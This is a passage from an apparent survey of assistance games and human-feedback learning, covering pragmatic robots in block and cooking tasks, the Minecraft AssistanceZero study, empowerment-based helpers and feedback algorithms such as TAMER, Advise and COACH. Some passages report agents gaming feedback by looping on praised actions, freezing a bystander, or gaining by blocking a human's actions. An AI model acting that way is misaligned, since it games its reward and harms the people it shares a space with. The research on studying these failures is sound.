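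In one of the cooking games that Malik and colleagues solved, a human can show a robot what she wants by doing nothing. She wants either a sandwich, made from bread and meat, or a soup that also needs tomatoes. In the optimal solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing for a turn if she wants a sandwich. Making bread would get some cooking done, but it wouldn't show which dish she wants, because both use bread. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have made tomatoes if she wanted soup, so when she does nothing, it infers that she wants a sandwich.

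Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, calculated the benefit in a simulated kitchen with four recipes. They modeled the human as Boltzmann-rational, so she tended to choose actions that led to good results once the robot had interpreted them. The robot used the same probabilities to update its belief. The table shows the share of games in which the pair made the right dish.

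| Human's rationality | Human not teaching, literal robot | Human teaching, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both players change between the two columns, and the table leaves out pairs in which only one has changed, so it doesn't separate the benefit of teaching from the benefit of expecting it.

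The human's best action and the correct interpretation of that action depend on each other, so Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the game.

### One round of reasoning about a block

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace this circle with the single round of reasoning described earlier, which involves four players:

1. H0 is a human who acts as if she were working alone.
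2. R1 is a literal robot that assumes the human is H0.
3. H2 is a pedagogic human who expects to work with R1 and chooses her action accordingly.
4. R3 is a pragmatic robot that assumes the human is H2.

Only R3 exists outside the calculation. It works through the other three before deciding how to respond to the real person.

In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, the human adds the third, and the robot adds the fourth. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

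If H0 wants the wide shape, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position will do, so she chooses the side half the time. Let b be the robot's prior belief in the wide shape. When R1 sees a block at the side, its new belief is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. With a prior of 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33. R1 still gives the tall shape the higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. If the human puts her block on top, R1 gives the tall shape a probability of 1 and puts the last block at the side, so either way the pair builds the tall shape. This happens whenever the prior is below one third, and making her more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes a human who never makes a mistake.

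H2 chooses her block by predicting what R1 will do next. Suppose R1 is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so it sometimes makes the worse move. With the same prior of 0.2, it follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time. After a top block, it places the last one at the side 88% of the time. H2 can expect these rewards:

| | Places her block at the side | Places her block on top |
|---|---|---|
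| Wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

H2 should place a block at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one. When the goal is the tall shape, H0 is indifferent between the two placements, but H2 prefers the top because a top block makes R1 certain of her goal. R3 can then infer that a human who wanted the tall shape would have used the top. When it sees a side block, its belief in the wide shape goes to 1 and it adds another block at the side.

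The argument holds only if R1 sometimes makes mistakes. If R1 always chose its best move, it would place a top block after a side one and a side block after a top one. H2 would then earn 2 with either action if she wanted the tall shape and 0 with either if she wanted the wide one, so she would have no reason to prefer the informative action. The algorithm avoids this tie by keeping some randomness in R1's choices.

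R3 can also be certain only if the human reliably picks the better action. Under the paper's formulas, a side block raises R3's belief from 0.2 to 0.95 if the human has β = 10, and to 0.71 if she has β = 5. If R1 is also more careful, with β = 5, the two actions become nearly equal for H2. A side block from a human with β = 5 then raises R3's belief only to 0.26, below the highest belief the literal robot can reach.

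The guarantee of an optimal pair after one round requires that H2's best actions for different goals don't overlap, and that the pair can take them and still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block task meets both conditions, but the paperclip game meets neither, because the informative action earns the human 0.02 less at θ = 0.49 and three actions can't identify every possible value of θ. Likewise, a cook with only five possible moves can't identify one of ten recipes in a single step.

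The algorithm checks both conditions and stops if either fails. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With ten goals and five actions each, that is 250 combinations, compared with the 49 million choices per step that the coordinator faced in a game of that size. But the researchers tested the algorithm only in simulation, on the block task, with two goals and two placements. They assumed that the human reasons exactly as H2 does and knows the robot's prior. They did not cover games in which an action only narrows down the possible goals, which they leave to future work.

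### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can badly misread a person who is only doing the task. Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot will put her block at the side half the time. R3 takes this as a request for the wide shape and spoils the result. The following average rewards are calculated from the payoffs in the block task for a prior of 0.2.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
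|---|---|---|
| Person isn't teaching | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Person is teaching | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The two mismatched pairs earn 1.6 and 1.2, which fits the proof in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*.

In the same paper, Milli and Dragan tested the two assumptions on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. The robots had to guess which of the eight reward functions each person had. As the proof predicts, wrongly assuming that people were teaching gave significantly worse guesses than wrongly assuming that they weren't. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly, so its worse result with real people came from how they differed from the model.

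Some people in the teaching group behaved as if they were only doing the task. The literal model better fit 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better fit only 70.0% of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% followed the pedagogic model and the rest the literal one, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so the mixture explains only part of its poor performance with real people. People must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

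Giving the robot a better model of the teachers didn't improve its guesses about their objectives. The model mixed literal and pedagogic choices, and it predicted the teachers' actions far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model did.

Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example that is easy to adapt to the kitchen. Suppose Ben records Ana's first move on nine days. On three soup days, she fetches an onion twice and a plate once. On six salad days, she fetches lettuce four times and a plate twice. Model A gives the plate a probability of one third for either recipe, which matches the record. Model B gives the plate the same probability for soup but two thirds for salad. The recorded moves are therefore four times as probable under model A as under model B.

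But Ben's task is to infer the recipe. If he starts from even odds and sees Ana fetch a plate, model A leaves his belief unchanged, while model B raises his belief in salad to two thirds. Salad was the recipe on two of the three plate days. Over all nine days, model B gives the true recipes a combined probability of 4/27, or 0.148, compared with 1/8, or 0.125, for model A. (The paper misprints model B's figure as a value that would reverse this result.) Model B does better only because its error offsets a prior that underestimates how often Ana wants salad. Still, the example shows that a designer who wants good inferences has to test the inferences themselves.

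### Whether responsiveness answers the objection

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot has an advantage over a literal one even if its model of the person is wrong. In their view, it responds more to what the person does, gives the person more control over the outcome, and is less overconfident.

The block task supports the claim about control. With a prior of 0.2, a person working with the literal robot gets the tall shape whatever she does, but with the pragmatic robot she gets the wide shape by using the side and the tall one by using the top. Oddly, the pragmatic robot always puts the last block at the side, wherever she puts hers, so her block alone decides the shape. She could take advantage of this without following the four-player reasoning if she noticed, after a few rounds, where the last block always goes.

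Until she notices, her choice of position determines the shape, but she doesn't know which position leads to which shape. If she wants the tall shape, she has an even chance of choosing the position that leads to the wide one, and the robot's next block ends the game before she can correct the mistake. The claim about overconfidence also fails here. After a misleading side block, the literal robot gives the wrong shape a probability of 0.33, while the pragmatic robot gives it a probability of 1.

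The reply therefore doesn't overturn the proof, which compares the rewards that the pairs earn, not the outcomes that a well-informed person could bring about. Which robot earns more depends on how many people teach. For a prior b below one third, the pragmatic robot comes out ahead in the block task if the share of people who teach is greater than

(1 − 3b) / (1 − b).

With a prior of 0.2, more than half of them must teach. With a prior of 0.01, more than 98% must, because otherwise the robot would give up the tall shape too often to serve the rare person who wants the wide one. Above a prior of one third, the two robots make the same moves. If the 70% figure from the tile experiment applied here, the pragmatic robot would do worse at any prior below about 0.13. Even this assumes that the people who teach do so the way the robot expects.

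Designers could raise that share by explaining the robot's conventions to its users. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that optimal policies might help train people to teach better. Milli and Dragan propose focusing instead on making robots easier to teach, which may mean making them simpler.

A robot might also try to recognise when someone is teaching. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* that people tend to see a movement as communicative if it is repetitive and unlikely to serve any outside purpose. The loops over safe tiles fit this description, but placing a block at the side doesn't, because it is also an ordinary step in building either shape. The cost-free signals that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's guarantee requires may therefore be among the hardest to recognise as teaching.

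If the robot can't recognise teaching in advance, it could start by interpreting actions pragmatically and change its approach when its interpretations turn out wrong. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports a related test with language models, using written instructions instead of actions. One speaker left out details that the listener was meant to fill in from context. A second speaker was more literal, so filling in details was often a mistake. When feedback suggested that the pragmatic reading was probably wrong, Gemini still chose it 70% of the time and GPT 79%. Claude chose it 92.4% of the time, the same rate as with the first speaker. With the literal speaker, some people kept the pragmatic reading but were less confident in it, while others began to vary their interpretations at random.

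## Training assistants when there are very many possible goals

The methods for assistance games described so far work through the possible goals one at a time, and even storing an exact belief requires one probability per goal. This is practical for ten recipes, but not when the goal is a house made of hundreds of blocks, each of which could be one of several materials. Earlier work had dealt with fewer than 20 goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals to test whether assistance games could work at that scale.

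### A house that only one player can see

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. The human knows what the finished house should look like, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the human's moves. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, although few of them are valid at any moment because players can't reach far.

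The reward depends on the *edit distance*, the smallest number of placements and breakages needed to turn the current blocks into the goal. An action that lowers the distance by one earns both players a point, and an action that raises it by one loses them a point. Suppose the goal has stone at a location that is now empty. Placing stone there earns a point, but placing wood loses one because someone must break the wood before placing the stone.

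The goals come from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft, so the assistant can learn what houses tend to look like. Some jobs require little knowledge of the particular house. Once the human has outlined the foundation, for example, the assistant can dig it out. But it can't add the final decorations without more specific evidence of what the human wants.

### Why trial and error led to doing nothing

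Laidlaw and colleagues started with a fixed model of the human, which turns the assistant's problem into a POMDP. They trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method in which the assistant plays many games and then becomes somewhat more likely to take the actions that did better than expected. The assistant easily learned to build houses when it could see the goal, but it learned to build almost nothing when it couldn't.

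The scoring helps explain this. If a block has probability *p* of being right, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. An untrained assistant is usually wrong, so early in training it mainly learns that placing and breaking blocks loses points. If it then stops doing both, it loses nothing, but it also gets no more practice at choosing the right blocks.

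The rest of the signal is noisy because the shared reward includes the points from the human's own moves. The simulated human places or breaks about 200 blocks per game, which makes the effect of one good block hard to detect. PPO has to learn from this signal both what the house will look like and how to help build it.

Across 1,000 test games, the standard PPO assistant built none of the house on average. Laidlaw and colleagues raised the average to 7% by removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training term that encouraged correct placements. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because the assistant may then gain by stopping the human from doing something the assistant could do itself.

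### Four predictions and a search

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with *tree search*, which simulates many sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it is given the rules and the winning condition. In the building game, the human's next actions and the blocks that will score are unknown to the assistant, so AssistanceZero's network has two additional outputs to predict them.

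| Output | What it estimates | How the search uses it | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | How promising each assistant move is | To decide which moves to try | The moves the search preferred |
| Value | Total reward from here on | To score the point where a simulation stops | The reward that followed |
| Goal | The probability of each block type at each location | To calculate the average reward for a move | The true house |
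| Human action | The probability of each human move | To simulate the human's reply | The human's actual move |

The network's goal output covers 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses with 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each location, instead of one for each house. These are enough to calculate a move's average reward because each block is scored separately. They can't represent the belief that a roof is either all wood or all stone, but the network recalculates them after every move, so one wooden block in the roof can change its prediction for the rest.

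Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the history *h* of the game so far, the search picks the assistant move *a* with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √(Σ_b N(h, b)) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the move's average value in earlier simulations, π is the action output, and N counts how often the search has tried a move. A larger *c* gives more weight to promising moves that it has rarely tried.
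2. The search draws a human move from the human-action output, works out the resulting blocks, and uses the goal output to calculate the average reward.
3. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before. There the network makes new predictions and estimates the remaining reward.
4. The search adds this estimate to the rewards along the way and updates Q for every move that led there.

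After many simulations, the assistant favours the move that the search tried most often.

The search also lets the assistant work out when to wait. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an empty location should hold wood. Placing wood there now has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Suppose the human also has a 40% chance of putting wood next to that location on her next move. If she does, the probability that the location should hold wood rises to 85%, and if she makes any other move, it falls to 10%. If the assistant waits and places wood only when she puts some next to the location, its expected reward is 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.28, ignoring discounting.

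Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero with the same simulated human they had used for PPO. The assistant built about 27% of the house on average. The human's placements and breakages fell from about 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the human alone. Turning off the search during these tests and relying on the action output made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO came from its training, not from extra computation during the game. The assistant did need its memory, since a version without memory built nothing useful in a separate comparison.

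### Choosing a simulated human

Because the assistant depends on its model of the person, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning, using PPO or AlphaZero, to earn as much reward as possible. Three imitated recordings of five people playing 18 games, nine alone and nine with an experienced player as the assistant. The other three used piKL, which combines an imitation model with tree search to look for moves that are both rewarding and typical of people. The table shows four of the eight models.

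| Human model | Cross-entropy with people's moves | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts people's moves. A value of 1.89 means the model typically gave the move a person made a probability of about 15%, while 12.23 means it gave that move about 1 in 200,000. The reward-maximising models predict people badly and build too quickly. The imitation model predicts single moves best but builds too slowly, apparently because its small errors add up. Adding search makes its predictions slightly worse but brings its speed close to people's.

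The match results partly from tuning. A setting in piKL controls how closely the model follows the imitation policy. The model had built 60% of the house after five minutes at one value and 36% at another, and the researchers chose a value in between.

They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with reward-maximising models did worst. This is a practical reason not to assume that people are roughly optimal, even when the aim is to help them rather than predict what they will do.

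The human model stays fixed while the assistant learns. A real person might choose more informative moves once she noticed that the assistant was responding to them, but the model can do this only if the people in the recordings did, and it has only eighteen games to learn from.

### Tests against other assistants and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained much as companies train language models. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the human's next move without seeing the goal, and acted only when it was confident, much like a code-completion tool. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate the experienced player who had acted as the assistant, which is called supervised fine-tuning. With the piKL human, these assistants built 2% and 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. Working alone, the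 human needed 245 placements and breakages, compared with 240 or 241 with the imitation-based assistants and 179 with AssistanceZero. The supervised fine-tuning used only the nine recorded games with an assistant, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

In a study that followed, sixteen people each built one house five times, first for practice and then alone, with the supervised assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert who couldn't see the goal. The order of the last four varied so that practice wouldn't favour any of them, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the supervised assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections.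 After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them.

The study didn't include an assistant trained with full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an assistant's outputs and it learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF suits this game poorly because most of an assistant's actions are movements, and nobody can easily say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. They add that supervised fine-tuning can perform nearly as well as RLHF in language models. Even so, the results show that AssistanceZero beat the first stage of the usual training process, but they don't show whether it would beat the full process.

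AssistanceZero also needs a large collection of realistic goals and a simulator that can score each move against the true goal. Nobody has such a collection for most of what people want from an assistant.

### Helping without inferring a goal

One response is to stop inferring goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions affect what happens later. Suppose Ana is stuck behind a trolley in a corner of the kitchen. Nothing she tries changes where she is, so her empowerment is zero. Ben can help without finding out what she is cooking, by moving the trolley so that she can go to the pot or the chopping board. If she then goes to each half the time, knowing her choice gives one bit of information about where she ends up.

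The assistant maximises

E = E[Σ_t γ^t · I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)],

where a_t is the person's action, s⁺ is a later state, and I is the mutual information between them, the quantity that was one bit in the example. Myers and colleagues call this *effective* empowerment because it depends on how the person actually behaves. If Ana always goes to the pot, her choice carries no information and the measure is zero, even if she could go anywhere. The assistant therefore has to see her pursue a variety of goals.

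They prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational person and a sufficiently long horizon, √E is at most β/e times the person's average reward, where e ≈ 2.72. High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. But the proof assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the states of the world, and real goals are not. For example, AssistanceZero can predict the rest of a house because most arrangements of blocks are not houses that anyone would build. The guarantee is also an average over goals, so it implies little about the reward for any particular goal.

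To estimate empowerment, Myers and colleagues train two predictors of future states, only one of which takes the person's current action as input. When that predictor gives a much higher probability to what happens later than the other does, the person's action must have affected the outcome, and the assistant receives a larger reward. They tested the method in three Overcooked kitchens with a simulated human that imitated recorded play.

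| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three. But the assistant that inferred rewards never clearly beat one that moved at random, so the comparison doesn't show how empowerment would fare against a good goal-inferring assistant. In one game, the empowering assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full. This followed the human's lead but was probably not the quickest way to serve soup.

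Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people, and the assistant has to be able to see the person's actions. They also describe a more basic problem: people often want things that reduce their options. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage it. In the kitchen, putting the last onions in the soup rules out every other onion dish, so if Ben cared only about Ana's empowerment, he might keep them out of the soup.

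Another objection is that helping the user may disempower other people nearby. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned either to empower the user or to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows how often, in 100 random layouts, the bystander had less influence over events with each type of assistant than with one that moved at random.

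| What the assistant can do | Empowering the user | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. In the last two rows, the assistant that inferred the user's goal was clearly worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent them. So the objection applies to any assistant that serves one person in a shared space, whatever its objective. When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander often gained influence, but the user earned significantly less reward.

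### Writing only the predictable part

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to assistants that suggest code as a person programs. They reason that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

They cut existing programs at random points and use a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of the original continuation. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three have a total probability of 0.86, and the fourth reduces it to 0.43, so the assistant should stop after three.

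In simulations with another language model as the programmer, this training raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% over a supervised baseline. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. The comparison assistant was the same model without the training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Participants preferred the trained assistant 78% of the time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from it.

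The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. By these figures, each person accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. People may therefore have preferred the trained assistant mainly because it interrupted them less. All the tests used competitive programming problems, which differ from everyday code.

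This training rule is similar to the one used for the Minecraft assistant that acted only when it could confidently predict the human's next move. That assistant built just 2% of the house. Completing the obvious part can save a programmer some typing, but it doesn't help the assistant learn what the programmer wants when that isn't obvious.

### Asking about what the user left out

An assistant that uses language can ask the user about their goal. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to turn a conversation into an assistance game. The messages are the actions, a written description of the task is the hidden goal, one language model plays the user, and another judges whether the assistant has completed the task. Because the reward comes at the end, asking a question can increase it even if the question delays the answer.

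Several recent systems take a similar approach. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes an assistant trained on simulated continuations of a conversation, so that each reply is rewarded for its later effects. The assistant performed 18.5% better than the comparison methods on tasks such as writing documents. In a study with 201 people, it raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%.

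M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measured more directly how much of a hidden goal an assistant can recover. They split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and turned the rest into an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, asked a simulated user questions and then wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details the description contained.

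For each request, the assistant made 32 attempts, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A detail that was easy to guess from the request would appear in most attempts and make little difference to the comparison, so the training mainly rewarded questions that uncovered something new.

When allowed one question per hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% before training. Without questions, the two versions recovered about 14% and 15%, so the training improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

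When the assistant could decide when to stop asking questions, training raised recovery by 45–58 percentage points. Much of this gain came from saying more, since it shrank to 6–17 points after adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions. The trained assistant also tended to stop too soon, which lowered its recovery by 7–13 points compared with asking a fixed number of questions.

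M R and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. The final images were closer to the photographs with the trained assistant, whose questions improved the match by an average of 0.016 on a standard measure of similarity, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained version. With the trained assistant, participants answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although the conversations contained more words.

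The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they knew exactly what they wanted. People asking for an image are often less sure, so a question may change what they want as well as reveal it. Similarity to a photograph is also not the same as satisfaction, and the study compared the assistant only with its untrained version.

Training with simulated users has its own risk. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a language model built to be an assistant is too cooperative when told to play a user, so tests with it can overestimate how well an assistant performs. The paper proposes training models specifically to imitate users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulator model both what users write and how they judge the assistant, since their words may not fully express that judgement.

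Making the simulated users more difficult hasn't solved the problem so far. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that assistants trained with users who withheld information served such users no better than assistants trained with forthcoming users. M R and colleagues got a similar result with simulated users who might stop answering at any time. When tested with these impatient users, an assistant trained with them recovered 65.9% of the details, while one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

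The impatient users stopped after a random number of questions, however good the questions were. Real participants answered fewer questions from the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough.

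## What a learner should take human feedback to mean

Besides answering questions, a person can guide a learner by reacting to what it has just done. For example, Ben puts an onion in the pot, and Ana says "good". This is *evaluative feedback*, which can be praise, blame or a score. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that people can give it even if they couldn't do the task themselves. But Ben has to interpret Ana's "good", and researchers have built algorithms based on at least four interpretations of such feedback.

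| What "good" might mean | In the kitchen | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The action earned a reward | Adding an onion is worth something in itself | Q-learning |
| The action has high long-run value | Adding an onion will lead to a good result | TAMER |
| The action is right | Ana would have added an onion too | Advise |
| The action is an improvement | Adding an onion beats what Ben usually does here | COACH |

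After Ana says "good" once, Ben should add an onion again whichever answer he accepts. The answers lead to different behaviour once Ana has praised several actions, or once she stops praising this one.

### Praise as a reward

The simplest approach is to put the feedback *f* where an ordinary algorithm expects a reward. In Q-learning, Ben updates his estimate of an action's value by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[f + γ·max Q(s′, a′)],

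where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over his next actions. If the feedback equals the true reward on average, his policy converges to the best one, provided that he tries every action often enough.

But people rarely give feedback like that. The true reward in the onion-soup kitchen is zero until someone serves the soup, so Ana would have to stay silent until then. If she praises useful steps along the way, Ben may find a loop that earns praise without making soup. Suppose she says "good", worth 1, whenever he picks up an onion, and says nothing when he puts it down. With γ = 0.9, picking up and putting down the same onion forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. Picking it up and adding it to the pot is worth only 1.9, even if she praises both steps. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in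 which such loops often led to unintended behaviour.

Ana could use reward shaping to end the loop, by giving Ben a penalty of about 1.1 each time he puts an onion down, but few people would calculate that while watching someone cook. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also notes that the classic guarantee covers shaping signals that stay fixed, whereas feedback changes during training.

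Treating feedback as reward has sometimes worked. Zhang and colleagues describe a system whose trainer gave rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. The system learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it wasn't.

### Praise as a judgement of long-run value

Another possibility is that Ana has already thought ahead, so Ben doesn't need to. This is the idea behind TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. Ben learns a function Ĥ that predicts Ana's feedback H, then takes the action with the highest prediction:

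w ← w + α·[H − Ĥ(s, a)]·∇Ĥ(s, a), and then a = argmax Ĥ(s, a).

Here *w* stands for the parameters of the prediction, and ∇Ĥ is the direction of change in *w* that raises the prediction. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) shows that this amounts to Q-learning with a discount factor of zero. The zero discount removes the loop. When Ben is holding an onion, he expects praise of 1 for adding it to the pot and 0 for putting it down, so he adds it.

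TAMER leads to the intended behaviour if Ana consistently rates the best action highest in every state and Ben tries enough actions to learn which one that is. It fails if she gives only the true one-step reward, because Ben would then expect zero for every action except serving and would have no reason to prefer carrying an onion to standing still.

TAMER also accounts for the delay in human feedback. People usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds makes about 18 choices in that window, so TAMER divides the feedback among recent actions according to how likely each is to be the one the person was judging.

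### Praise as a label

Ana may simply mean that the action was right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, built an algorithm called Advise on this assumption in 2013. It assumes that Ana knows the right action but that each label is correct only with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

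C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Suppose labels are correct 80% of the time, and adding an onion has received three more positive labels than negative ones. The probability that adding the onion is right is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512/0.520, or about 0.985. Each positive label multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, each negative label divides them by 4, and silence leaves them unchanged. The probability therefore depends only on the difference between the two counts, so thirteen positive labels and ten negative ones give the same probability as three positive labels and no negative ones.

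This formula treats each action separately. If Ana has exactly one right action in mind, labels for the other actions count too, and the probability of action *a* is proportional to

C^Δ_a · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions).

If fetching a plate is the only alternative and has a net score of two, the probability that the onion is right falls from 0.985 to 0.8.

Ben can combine this policy with one learned from the task's own reward by multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If his experience favours the plate by 70% to 30%, but the labels favour the onion by 98.5% to 1.5%, he adds the onion about 96% of the time.

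If C is above 0.5 and Ana keeps giving labels, Ben eventually becomes certain of the right action. But this depends on Ana's mistakes being random. If she wrongly believes that the plate comes first and says so ten times, Advise multiplies the odds on the plate by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, averaging results over 500 runs. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the same learner's performance without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while converting the labels into rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise scored higher than the reward method in Frogger (0.22 to 0.05) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 to 0.17).

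Advise had the advantage of being given C. The researchers tuned the size of the rewards using perfect feedback and kept the same settings for imperfect feedback.

### Praise as an improvement

In all three interpretations so far, Ana's response to an action doesn't depend on how Ben usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that it does, and that feedback resembles the action's *advantage* over his current policy:

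A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the average value of the actions he would take in that state. Suppose adding an onion is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 0. If Ben adds an onion 20% of the time, his average is 0.2, so Ana should praise the onion by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Once he adds it 90% of the time, she should praise it by only 0.1.

| How often Ben adds an onion | Feedback for adding it | Feedback for the alternative |
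|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 |

A learner that treats praise as a fixed reward will mistake this decline for failure. Suppose there is also a mediocre action worth 0.5. While Ben nearly always does the worst thing, Ana praises the mediocre action by about 0.5 and the onion by about 1. Later, when he adds an onion nine times out of ten and takes the mediocre action otherwise, his actions are worth 0.95 on average, so Ana praises the onion by only 0.05. If he still remembers 0.5 for the mediocre action, he may switch back to it, and Ana then has to scold him for an action she used to praise.

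COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) avoids this by using feedback to change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α·f·∇ log π(a | s).

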